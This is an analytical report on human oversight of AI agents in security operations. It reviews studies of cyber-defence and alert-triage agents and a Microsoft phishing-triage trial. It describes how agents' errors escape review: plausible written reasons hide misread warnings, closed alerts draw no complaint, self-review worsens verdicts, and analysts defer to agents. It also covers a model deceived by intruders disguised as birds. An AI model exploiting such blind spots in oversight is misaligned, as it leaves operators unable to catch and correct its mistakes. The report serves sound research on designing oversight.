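Castro and colleagues let the defenders warn each other by broadcasting eight bits at every step. Five bits showed which parts of the network malicious activity had come from, two showed how badly the sender's own part was compromised, and one showed whether the sender was busy. In several cases an agent treated a warning from agent 3 as if agent 4 had sent it. Agents also misread levels of compromise and security events, and changed the meaning of actions. Before the researchers defined "Remove" in the prompt, the model took it to mean disconnecting the computer.

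These mistakes matter for oversight because every decision came with a written reason. An analyst who reads "agent 4 reports a compromised administrator account" sees a good reason to block agent 4's zone. Only the original message shows that the warning came from agent 3, so an analyst who checked only the agent's explanation would have missed the error.

### Rules written for another kind of agent

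Castro and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The trained defenders had practised against the scoring, while the language models' prompt did not mention that a score existed. The prompt also described Restore and traffic blocking as disruptive, which may be why the o3-mini agent, the one the researchers studied most closely, avoided Restore. The language-model agents also had almost no memory. Each request to the model contained the current observation and the agent's last action, but the simulator reports an event only at the step when it happens, so an alert could be missing from the next request.

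Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, also found that if an agent gives an order before its previous action has finished, the simulator discards the new order without an error message. Analyse takes two steps, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. Castro and colleagues' agents could see that an action was in progress, but their prompt did not offer waiting as an option. In one episode, 101 of 499 decisions fell into a group whose common theme was ordering an analysis while a decoy was still being set up.

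The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore order, including discarded ones, a penalty missing from the competition's published reward tables. The released version of KEEP holds back its orders while an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −287, almost entirely because of penalties for Restores that never ran.

This trap probably explains little of the 2,000-point gap between the two teams. A discarded order changes nothing on the network, and the o3-mini agent avoided the one action that carries a penalty. However, the team that scored −2,547 used GPT-4o-mini, whose action counts are not published. The missing memory and the hidden scoring seem more likely causes, but the researchers did not test them separately.

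Two episodes is also a very small sample. Rice and colleagues found that randomness in KEEP's own choices typically changed a single episode's score by about 60 points. That is far too little to explain a gap of 2,000 points, but small differences between the language models could easily be due to chance.

### Authority in a drone-defence game

Ullah and colleagues used a drone game rather than a simulated computer network. Four defending drones guard an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. If any intruder gets in, that counts as a breach and the defenders lose. When a defender intercepts an intruder, both are destroyed. Every second, each defender scores the tasks it could take on, such as chasing an intruder, guarding a station or scouting, and an auction then gives each task to one defender.

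"Authority" here means how far the language model may change these scores. With the default weights, and before subtracting costs such as travel, chasing an intruder is worth

*V* = ρ(1.2 + π*UO*)

where *U* is how urgent the threat is, *O* is the defender's opportunity to catch the intruder, π is a priority and ρ is a multiplier.

At low authority, the model chooses one of four preset strategies, gives each intruder a priority of 0.5, 1 or 2, and marks up to three preferred tasks. Each intruder's multiplier stays at 1. At high authority, the model sets all twelve weights in the scoring formula, within fixed ranges, and gives each intruder a multiplier between 0 and 2.

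Suppose an intruder has a *UO* of 0.6. Chasing it is worth 1.8 at normal priority and 1.5 at low priority. Guarding a station is worth at most 0.55 by default, so a defender will usually chase even a low-priority intruder. At high authority, a multiplier of zero makes the chase worth nothing, and the intruder can fly on unopposed. This is similar to the difference in alert triage between moving an alert to the bottom of the queue and closing it.

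When the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defended the network, intruders got through in 15% of episodes at low authority and 53% at high authority, a difference of 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 30 to 45). These figures cover four conditions of the defenders' radio network. Ullah and colleagues then gave high authority to a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with four intruders and a perfect radio network. The table shows how many of 30 episodes ended in a breach under those conditions.

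| Model | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 7 |

Flash-Lite rarely used the power to ignore an intruder, which looks like the dangerous part of high authority. Only about 2% of the multipliers it set were zero. Once it knew of one intruder, it typically raised the value of chasing and cut the value of watching and scouting below the minimum that low authority allows. Across the four radio conditions, intruders then went unseen for 53% of their time, compared with 41% at low authority. A SOC would make the same mistake if it put every analyst on the first incident and stopped reading new alerts. A person approving each change would have found the mistake hard to spot, because taking a known threat more seriously sounds sensible every time.

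GPT-6.1 Sol put more effort into searching for intruders. Intruders went undetected for 39% of their time in the network, but once detected, they had no defender pursuing them for 24% of the time, compared with 8% for Flash-Lite at low authority.

### Is it the decision or the model that needs oversight?

Ullah and colleagues conclude that an agent's authority should depend on the capability of its model. Their evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the table has no result for GPT-6.1 Sol with low authority. GPT-6.1 Sol with high authority did as well as Flash-Lite with low authority, with intruders getting through in seven of 30 episodes for each. If intruders had got through in only two of 30 episodes when GPT-6.1 Sol had low authority, the extra authority would have harmed the stronger model's performance too. The tie is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 24 points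 either way, and the researchers added the comparison of high and low authority after seeing some results.

Another part of the study gives better support. There, one model commanded all four defenders, so each model tested had the same authority. Intruders got through in 15 of 60 episodes under Flash-Lite and 8 of 60 under GPT-6.1 Sol. When one defender sent false position reports, the figures were 22 and 4. The second difference is too large to be mainly luck.

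A model's capability should be judged by its record on the decision in question, not by its general intelligence. The part of the released KEEP that chooses actions has fewer than half a million parameters and cannot write a sentence. A retrained version of it still beat language models with far more general knowledge, because it had been trained for that job under those rules.

An agent with a good record can still fail if an attacker can change what it sees. In a smaller test with pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol at high authority ignored real intruders in 1% of its answers. When the intruders were disguised as birds, it ignored them in 59%, and its team destroyed 4 of 20 intruders instead of all 20. A one-sentence warning in the prompt cut the 59% to zero, and the team then destroyed 14. These figures come from only five episodes each, but the drop from 20 to 4 is large. The model and its authority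 were the same throughout, so anyone who tested it only without disguises would have badly misjudged how far to trust it.

Less authority would not obviously have helped. Flash-Lite's team at low authority also destroyed only 4 of 20 disguised intruders, and at least one got through in each of the five episodes. Limiting authority has drawbacks too. When harmless birds and civilian drones were present, GPT-6.1 Sol at high authority ignored nearly all of them and lost no defenders to them, while Flash-Lite at low authority lost four. Most of Flash-Lite's losses began with a misjudgement, but even when it judged correctly, it could not take a harmless object off the list. Similarly, if an agent can rank alerts but not close them, people still have to deal with the whole queue.

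So the need for oversight depends on both the model, which largely determines how often mistakes happen, and the decision, which determines how much damage a mistake does. A strong model with a good record might reasonably disable the payroll clerk's account on its own, since that is easy to undo. Wiping the payroll server calls for a much lower error rate, and the hospital cannot be sure that a rate measured in tests will hold against an attacker who adapts. A SOC should still start with Ghanem's questions about an action's reversibility and possible damage, but it should also ask how often this model gets this decision right. It should ask that again whenever it changes the model, especially if it switches to a cheaper one.

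Sorting decisions by their possible damage also answers part of the objection that people are too slow. In one CAGE 4 episode, five agents make up to 2,500 choices between them. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about seven hours. KEEP completes about 77 Restores per episode, and a person could review only those. Rice and colleagues found that in only 45.6% of cases was an intruder on the computer just before the Restore finished, so KEEP wiped about 42 clean computers per episode. It is unknown whether an analyst could have identified the clean ones from the available alerts.

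Neither study settles how much authority is safe to give an agent on a real network. The question is fairly new even in simulation. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that only plans with one that also controls tactics, in simulated networks of different sizes. Its authors know of no earlier systematic comparison of this kind.

### What the simulations leave out

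Real users are much less predictable than simulated ones. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) warns that the CybORG simulator under-represents user activity and makes attackers and defenders take turns, though real attackers do not. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that a defender trained without harmless users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

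In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured how much users matter. They built a network of 37 virtual machines and ran an automated attacker in it for two hours at a time. The automated defenders could shut a machine down or cut its traffic to the rest of the network. These defenders followed fixed rules or used reinforcement learning, so the results apply to language-model agents only by analogy.

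When the researchers added simulated staff who sent emails and opened files, the defenders' costs rose by 80% to 109% against an attacker that went almost straight for the payroll machine. Ordinary work had set off false alerts, and the defenders reacted to them. Five people with experience of log analysis also did the task with staff present:

| Defender, with staff present | Cost against the direct attacker | Cost against the exploring attacker |
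|---|---|---|
| Five people (three and two) | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Best automated defender | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Worst automated defender | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |

People did best overall because they were better at recognising false alerts. But against the direct attacker, they did no better than leaving the network undefended. These results come from five people, which is a very small sample.

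These costs depend on the fixed value the researchers gave each machine. Nyberg and colleagues caution that a single number may not capture what users and operators need. The hospital's payroll server, for example, matters far more just before payday than just after.

Logs in a real SOC are also incomplete. The attacker in the 37-machine network started from a computer with no monitoring software, which the defenders could neither see nor shut down. Many hospitals have an old machine like that. The drone game, by contrast, gave defenders perfect sensors within their field of view and paused while the models decided what to do. Decisions were due every second, but GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds to make one, so it might lose some of its advantage in real time.

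Simulations can lose a supervisor's orders. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor to CAGE 4 that knew exactly which computers the attacker controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. When the supervisor sent its orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL, another trained defender, mostly because the agents were busy. When it waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect with either. Lost orders accounted for most of the difference between the two defenders, which the researchers had at first taken as evidence that H-MARL was harder to direct. A person on the loop in a real SOC could face the same problem, so an agent's controls need to confirm that a stop or reversal has happened.

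## Closing alerts: what agents missed when they investigated alone

A person on the loop can reverse only the decisions they notice, and a wrongly closed alert prompts no complaint. An agent should therefore need more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Analysts see every false alarm the agent escalates, but they see a missed attack only if it comes to light some other way. A SOC that adjusts its agent whenever analysts complain will therefore tend to make it close more alerts.

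*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two mistakes also have different causes. An agent that escalates harmless activity has typically seen something ambiguous and been cautious, whereas one that closes an alert about a real attack has more likely failed to find the evidence or misread it. The paper gives this as a reason for its scoring method but does not test it.

### Five ways to organise an investigation

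*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues in October 2026, tests how agents go about closing alerts. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. The agent starts with one alert and decides for itself what to look up in the logs. It can find related alerts, follow a user name or network address, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then escalates or closes the alert.

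The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same search tools and model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and scores.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts closed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 |
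| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 |

The simplest design did best and still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. CoVe used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%.

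The designs often missed different alerts. All five closed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and at least one escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them escalated would have missed only those 26, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms. Self-Consistency instead takes a majority vote, which can overrule the one run that found something. Majority voting makes sense when a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is not the case here.

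### When a search finds nothing

ReAct closed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, and 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned records. Direct-Prompt closed 44 of 55 when its searches returned no records, and 47 of 170 when at least one did.

An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The hospital's agent might search the payroll server for the clerk's account between two and three in the morning and find no trace of it, because the intruder had gone to a different machine. The agent might then treat this as a sign that the login was harmless.

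The way an agent searched affected whether it escalated an attack, though the alerts that led to empty searches may also have been harder. On the 120 attack alerts for which both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records. Its later searches also seem to have led it to drop its suspicions. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results.

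A supervisor could easily overlook an agent's habit of closing alerts when it finds no records, because those closures are usually correct. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. In a real SOC, where attacks are far rarer, nearly all such closures would be correct, so the agent's track record would look excellent.

The five designs missed attacks 602 times in total. In 391 of those cases, the agent closed the alert even though it had found at least one record, so empty searches don't explain every miss.

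### Agents that checked their own verdicts

Self-Refine and CoVe, which both reconsider a verdict before making it final, introduced more errors than they corrected, though this kind of review might seem an inexpensive substitute for a human check. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

| Design | Missed attacks before and after review | False alarms before and after review |
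|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 109, then 115 | 8, then 65 |
| CoVe | 104, then 158 | 16, then 69 |

Self-Refine's review mostly created extra work for analysts, while CoVe's also lost 54 attacks that the agent had already caught. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent reinterpreted the evidence it had without looking up anything new. A SOC could let the review reopen closed alerts but never close an escalated one. Under that rule, Self-Refine would still have added at least 57 false alarms and recovered at most 16 attack alerts.

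Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported this weakness in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from elsewhere. Prompting the models with a word such as "But" or "However" helped, so they had at least some ability to correct themselves that they weren't using.

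Starting a new session, which might free an agent from attachment to its earlier reasoning, made no clear difference in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a test with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. Reviews by the original model scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the old one, a difference small enough to be chance. One new-session review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors (about 85), compared with 42.7% (about 64) for two new-session reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

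A model reviewing its own work can also be too suspicious. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems, of which it got 52 right. When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong ones but also 18 of the 52 right ones. A reviewer from another developer, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 27 wrong answers and only one right one, and led to more correct final answers. That makes gpt-oss-20b the better reviewer for mathematics, but the choice is less clear for triage. If a rejected closure goes to an analyst, an overly suspicious reviewer wastes some of the analyst's time but lets fewer attacks through.

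A SOC might instead let the agent close only the alerts it is confident about, but this works only if the agent is more confident when it is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents how likely their finished work was to succeed. Telling them to look for bugs first made them less overconfident, cutting the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. But their ability to tell their successes from their failures, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, stayed at about 0.55 for the GPT model and rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for the Claude model. A cut-off based on such confidence would let many wrong closures through.

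### Less evidence before closing

The third fault that Tsegai and colleagues found is that the agents put too little effort into investigating alerts before closing them. An analyst who knows that nobody will look at an alert again ought to search harder before closing it. But the five designs made about as many searches before closing as before escalating, with a difference of at most 25% either way. Four of them found less before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned something before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

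Part of this is natural, since a real attack leaves more evidence to find. But none of the five designs required a fuller search before the agent closed an alert. An agent that stops once it has a plausible answer will often stop early and call the alert harmless, because that is the usual answer.

### A redesign with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the investigation into four roles:

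1. An investigator decides what to search for and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
2. An ordinary program runs the searches and records every result, including the empty ones, in a log that no role can rewrite.
3. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. A judge decides the case or orders another round of searching, up to three rounds in all.

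AIDA can close an alert only if it finds a positive sign that the activity was harmless or searches thoroughly enough to justify closure. It averaged 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one.

On the same 1,247 alerts, with the same model, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to people, including 218 from the attack and 12 false alarms. It caught 84 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt and raised about 11 more false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. In a smaller experiment, *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) also found that a structured workflow gave more accurate verdicts than a baseline without one.

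It would be natural to credit the challenger and the judge, but the evidence points elsewhere. The judge overturned the investigator's verdict 31 times and was right every time, yet all 31 cases were false alarms. It never rescued an attack that the investigator wanted to close. The researchers also removed roles one at a time, using 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

| Roles | Missed attacks | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
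|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system. Adding the other roles removed four false alarms but used more than five times as much computing. With numbers this small, a difference of one or two alerts could easily be due to chance.

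Most of the reduction in missed attacks therefore seems to come from how the investigator works, which fits Song's finding that a fresh session adds little by itself. The investigator is told that closing an alert is the riskier decision, that it should try other searches when one comes back empty, and that in a scan the alert itself may be the only sign of the attack. This is useful for a SOC because instructions are easy to change.

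AIDA's results still depend on its model. It missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts with gpt-oss-120b in every role, but four with Qwen3.5 9B, a far smaller model.

### Almost all the attack alerts came from web scanning

Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Both rules trigger on faulty requests to a web server. Attackers send hundreds of these requests when they scan a site for hidden pages and vulnerable software. The sample contained no harmless alerts from either rule.

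A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, and on most real networks the same policy would overwhelm analysts with harmless errors. But its success here means that ALERT-BENCH provides little evidence about whether AIDA can tell a malicious web error from an innocent one. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the warning about scans may suit this attack unusually well.

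AIDA missed three of the 220 alerts from the two web-scanning stages and four of the five from other stages. Tsegai and colleagues rightly say that five alerts are too few to support a conclusion. Still, the four misses included one of the only two alerts about the attacker gaining administrator rights, the step a hospital would least want to miss. Three of the seven missed alerts differed from harmless log entries only in the time and a process number, so they may have been impossible to identify from the alert alone.

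The same concentration makes the older designs look worse than they were. All 225 alerts came from a single attack, a scan, and an analyst needs only one good alert to start investigating it. Direct-Prompt missed 40.4% of the alerts, but it escalated the other 134, so an analyst would very likely still have investigated the scan.

The researchers also ran AIDA on a second attack, which included password cracking and data theft. Of 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. AIDA missed one of these and raised two false alarms. One miss in 20 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 1% to 24%. The missed alert concerned a web address that the attacker's scan had requested only once. The investigator searched for that address, found only the original alert, and closed it. The challenger and the judge had the same limited evidence and agreed.

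### Amazon's test of its own agent

Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services report a similarly low miss rate from a broader set of attacks. They took 129 patterns from past security incidents, replayed them in test cloud accounts and had a language model generate variations, which security engineers checked. This gave 794 cases, 475 of them attacks. Amazon's agent missed 14 of the attacks (2.9%) and flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases (26.6%).

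These are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of one to three percentage points. One point is nearly five attacks, so the agent probably missed noticeably more than 14 in some runs. The averages also don't show whether the agent missed the same attacks each time. Repeating the investigation would help only with attacks that the agent misses in some runs and catches in others.

To reflect the higher cost of a missed attack, the researchers combine the share of attacks detected (*D*) and the share of harmless cases rejected (*R*) into one score:

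*F*₃ = 10*DR* ÷ (9*R* + *D*)

The agent scores 0.94. The paper gives human analysts a score of about 0.86, based on detecting 85–90% of attacks and rejecting 70–80% of harmless cases. (The paper prints the formula with *D* and *R* swapped in the denominator, which would give the agent 0.75, but its results match the version used here.)

The human figures are not a fair comparison. The study attributes them to "SOC operational data" but gives no source or number of analysts, and nothing indicates that the analysts worked on the same cases as the agent. It is also unclear how a SOC would know that its analysts detect 85–90% of attacks, since it can count only the missed attacks it later discovers. The true rate might be lower, or it might be higher on cases as clear-cut as these. The study supports the claim that the agent missed few simulated attacks, but not the claim that it outperforms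 people.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The breakdown by attack type agrees with the 14 missed attacks but implies about 100 false alarms rather than 85. The paper also reports that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases, which cannot be the overall average because it is higher than the share for any attack type.

When evidence was lacking, Amazon's agent tended to send alerts to people, whereas the five ALERT-BENCH designs tended to close them. Amazon's agent could read records of activity in the cloud account but not what programs did inside a machine, so it had almost no evidence about malicious files. In that category it missed only about two of 54 attacks but flagged about 38 of 73 harmless cases. People still have to review the doubtful cases that such an agent sends them.

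### Finding the evidence is harder than judging it

Newer models do well when the evidence comes with the alert, but an agent in a security operations centre has to find that evidence first. Jajodia and colleagues gave models 135 alerts, each with the relevant recording of network traffic. Of these alerts, 55 came from attacks. GPT-5 missed three attacks and raised no false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one attack and raised seven false alarms.

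*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents search for evidence, using eleven models and 370 cases based on reports of advanced attacks. On average, the agents found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that could be found in the logs, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. An agent can recognise that an alert is serious without finding every action, so these figures don't measure how often agents miss attacks. But an analyst who checks a closure by reading the agent's report may see much less evidence than the agent found, and far less than the logs contain.

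### Does a person have to confirm each closure?

These results could mean that a person must be involved whenever an agent proposes to close an alert. Ordinary designs missed between 91 and 158 of 225 attack alerts, and agents were poor at catching their own mistakes. Even AIDA missed most of the few attack alerts that did not come from web scanning. In all seven of its misses, the challenger raised only a weak objection, so an analyst who reviewed only cases where the roles disagreed would have found none of them.

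Better design may instead remove most of the need for human oversight. AIDA cut the misses from 91 to seven, and Amazon's agent missed about 3% of a more varied set. In the SOCs that Mohsin and colleagues describe, teams ignore two thirds of their alerts, so even an imperfect agent may be better than nobody looking. Neither ALERT-BENCH nor SIR-Bench gave people the same alerts, so neither shows how many a tired analyst would have missed.

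Having analysts confirm every closure is unrealistic. With AIDA, they would have had to read the 1,017 closed alerts as well as the 230 escalated ones, which is all the work they had before. Their approval would also help only if they questioned verdicts of "harmless". Microsoft's phishing trial examined whether analysts do this.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) offers a way between the two. Its agent uses 100 past alerts of one type from a large company's SOC to write and repeatedly revise its own triage instructions. It may close alerts of that type only if its instructions catch every known threat among the 100. If no version does, people handle all alerts of that type. The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The counts are rounded averages of three runs.

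| Alert type | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0 of 66 | 29 of 84 |
| Suspicious programs | 12 of 60 | 68 of 90 |
| Password theft from memory | 0 of 19 | 62 of 131 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0 of 5 | 142 of 145 |

The results for suspicious programs show the limits of such a gate. The agent had caught all 40 known threats among the past alerts, but it missed about a fifth of the 60 later ones. Two similar methods without the gate did worse, missing between 25 and 31. For password theft, the agent's mistakes were safer. It escalated many harmless alerts about programs it had not seen before, after the company started using new software.

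Some of the perfect scores are also more reliable than others. Catching all 66 phishing threats is fairly strong evidence, but catching five out of five is weaker, because an agent that misses 45% of threats would still catch all five about one time in twenty. The "correct" answers are the analysts' past decisions, so if they wrongly closed an alert about a real attack, it counts as harmless and the agent learns to close similar alerts.

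Chen and colleagues therefore want people to keep checking a sample of closed alerts, and want any missed threat to lead to a new set of instructions. Random checks find rare mistakes slowly. If analysts had checked 100 of AIDA's 1,017 closed alerts, they would have had about an even chance of finding at least one of the seven missed attacks, and real SOCs have far fewer attacks to find. Checking the alerts closed after a search returned nothing would have uncovered four of the seven, but searches for harmless alerts often returned nothing too, so analysts could have many alerts to check.

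The second reading seems right for common, well-tested types of alert, and the first for the rest. The hospital could let an agent close phishing alerts once it has caught several dozen recent threats without a miss, and keep checking a sample. It should be stricter where closing an alert also cancels an automatic response to the attack. The hospital will probably never see enough attacks on administrator accounts or the payroll server to measure the agent's error rate on those alerts. Because these alerts are few and a miss could do serious damage, an analyst should investigate each one before it is closed, starting from the logs rather than the agent's report.

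## Reviewing an agent's verdicts: Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how often analysts reject wrong verdicts from Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which was testing its own product a month before general release.

### 25 emails and two planted mistakes

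The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent got all 93 right, which left no mistakes for the analysts to catch, so Bono planted some. For example, a malicious email posing as a Microsoft 365 message received a "harmless" verdict and the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one.

The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct for four attacks and 19 harmless emails. One further attack carried a planted "harmless" verdict, and one further harmless email carried a planted "malicious" verdict. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

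| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Verdicts, explanations and overall accuracy |

Bono told the Aware group that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct, which was true of the group's 25 emails. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate. They scored four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email.

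In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts never see them. In the trial, the Aware group read all 25 emails. To estimate results in normal use, Bono combined the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

### What the 6.5-fold gain measures

Under that rule, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many real threats per analyst minute as the Control group. F1 rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93.

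Both figures hold only if the agent makes no mistakes. Yet Bono reports that the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal tests on large samples. With an agent of that quality, the gain per minute falls to 5.0 times and the gain in F1 to 48%. If one reported email in five is an attack, instead of about one in eight, the gain per minute falls further, to 3.1 times.

About 83% of the 6.5-fold gain came from not reading the emails that the agent had cleared, and the other 17% came from the verdicts and explanations. Skipping the cleared emails saves so much because an unaided analyst has to read eight or nine emails to reach one attack, while an analyst with a flawless agent reads only attacks. This also explains the perfect precision behind the 77%, since an analyst who sees only attacks cannot raise a false alarm.

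Microsoft's launch announcement, *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), omits the reference to time from the claim and lists "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results. Unaided analysts in the trial already found 79% of the attacks, so analysts with the agent's help could not have found 6.5 times as many.

The effect on missed attacks is less reassuring than the effect on speed. With an 80% accurate agent, average recall was 70% for the Aware group and 79% for the Control group. Bono estimates the loss at four percentage points after adjusting for experience. Because this loss is not statistically significant, Bono concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss of several points, and Bono gave three points as an example of an acceptable difference when stating the research question.

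Bono also compares analysts who have the agent with analysts who don't, but not with the agent alone. An agent with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.80. When analysts reviewed the emails the agent flagged, the F1 was 0.77.

### How analysts treated wrong verdicts

The trial's most useful result for oversight comes from the planted mistakes.

| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware | Control |
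|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Recognised the attack | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", planted mistake | Took a harmless email for an attack | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | Recognised the email as harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", planted mistake | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The analysts did not simply accept "malicious" verdicts. The Aware group was about as likely as the Control group to accept a false one, and the small differences in the top two rows could be due to chance. Aware analysts also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9.

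A "harmless" verdict affected analysts much more. It stopped many of them from raising a false alarm when it was correct, but when it was wrong they missed 46% of the attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who had not seen it.

Each analyst judged only one planted "harmless" verdict, so these percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The 29-point difference is too large to be mainly luck, but its 95% confidence interval, calculated from those counts, runs from roughly 12 to 46 points. The order of the emails may also have contributed. Aware analysts saw the planted attack only after five flagged emails, while Control analysts could see it at any point. The Blind group read the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would have separated the two effects, but Bono does not report it.

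The scoring rewarded analysts for agreeing with the agent, so automation bias may not be the only explanation. In 100 emails that the agent had cleared, about five would be attacks, and an analyst who accepted every verdict would score 95 points. The Aware analysts' answers would score about 92, and the Control group's unaided judgement only about 78, because unaided analysts mistook 35% of harmless emails for attacks. Unaided judgement would score highest only if catching an attack were worth more than about eight points. Analysts who know that a missed attack can shut down a hospital might therefore be less willing to accept the agent's verdict than these analysts were.

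### The case against reviewing cleared emails

Bono concludes that people should not review the emails that the agent clears. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most reported emails are harmless, so reading the cleared ones takes most of the analysts' time.
2. Analysts who see a "harmless" verdict are likely to agree with it anyway.
3. Their review of cleared emails therefore adds very little protection.
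4. They are as careful as unaided analysts with flagged emails, so their time is better spent there.
5. The agent should therefore close the cleared emails without review.

This argument is serious and applies well beyond phishing. If reviewers always agreed with an agent, their reviews would take time without catching any errors, and managers would wrongly believe that somebody was checking.

The claim about time is sound. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms in most organisations. But analysts' agreement with the agent doesn't show that their review protects against its mistakes. Analysts agreed with most "harmless" verdicts because most were correct. When the verdict was wrong, 54% of the analysts rejected it.

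Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 100 of them attacks, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It flags 80 attacks and 20 harmless emails. The 900 emails it clears include 20 attacks. Reviewers would catch about 17 of those 20 if they didn't see the agent's verdicts. Seeing the verdicts would cut that by about a third, to about 11, which is still more than half of the attacks the agent missed.

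The table applies the trial's rates and reading times to these 1,000 emails. Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.

| What the analysts read | Hours | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 flagged emails | 4 | 70 | 11 |
| Those, and the 900 cleared emails with verdicts shown | 32 | 81 | 134 |
| Those, and the 900 cleared emails with verdicts hidden | 40 | 87 | 319 |
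| All 1,000 emails, with no agent | 39 | 82 | 318 |

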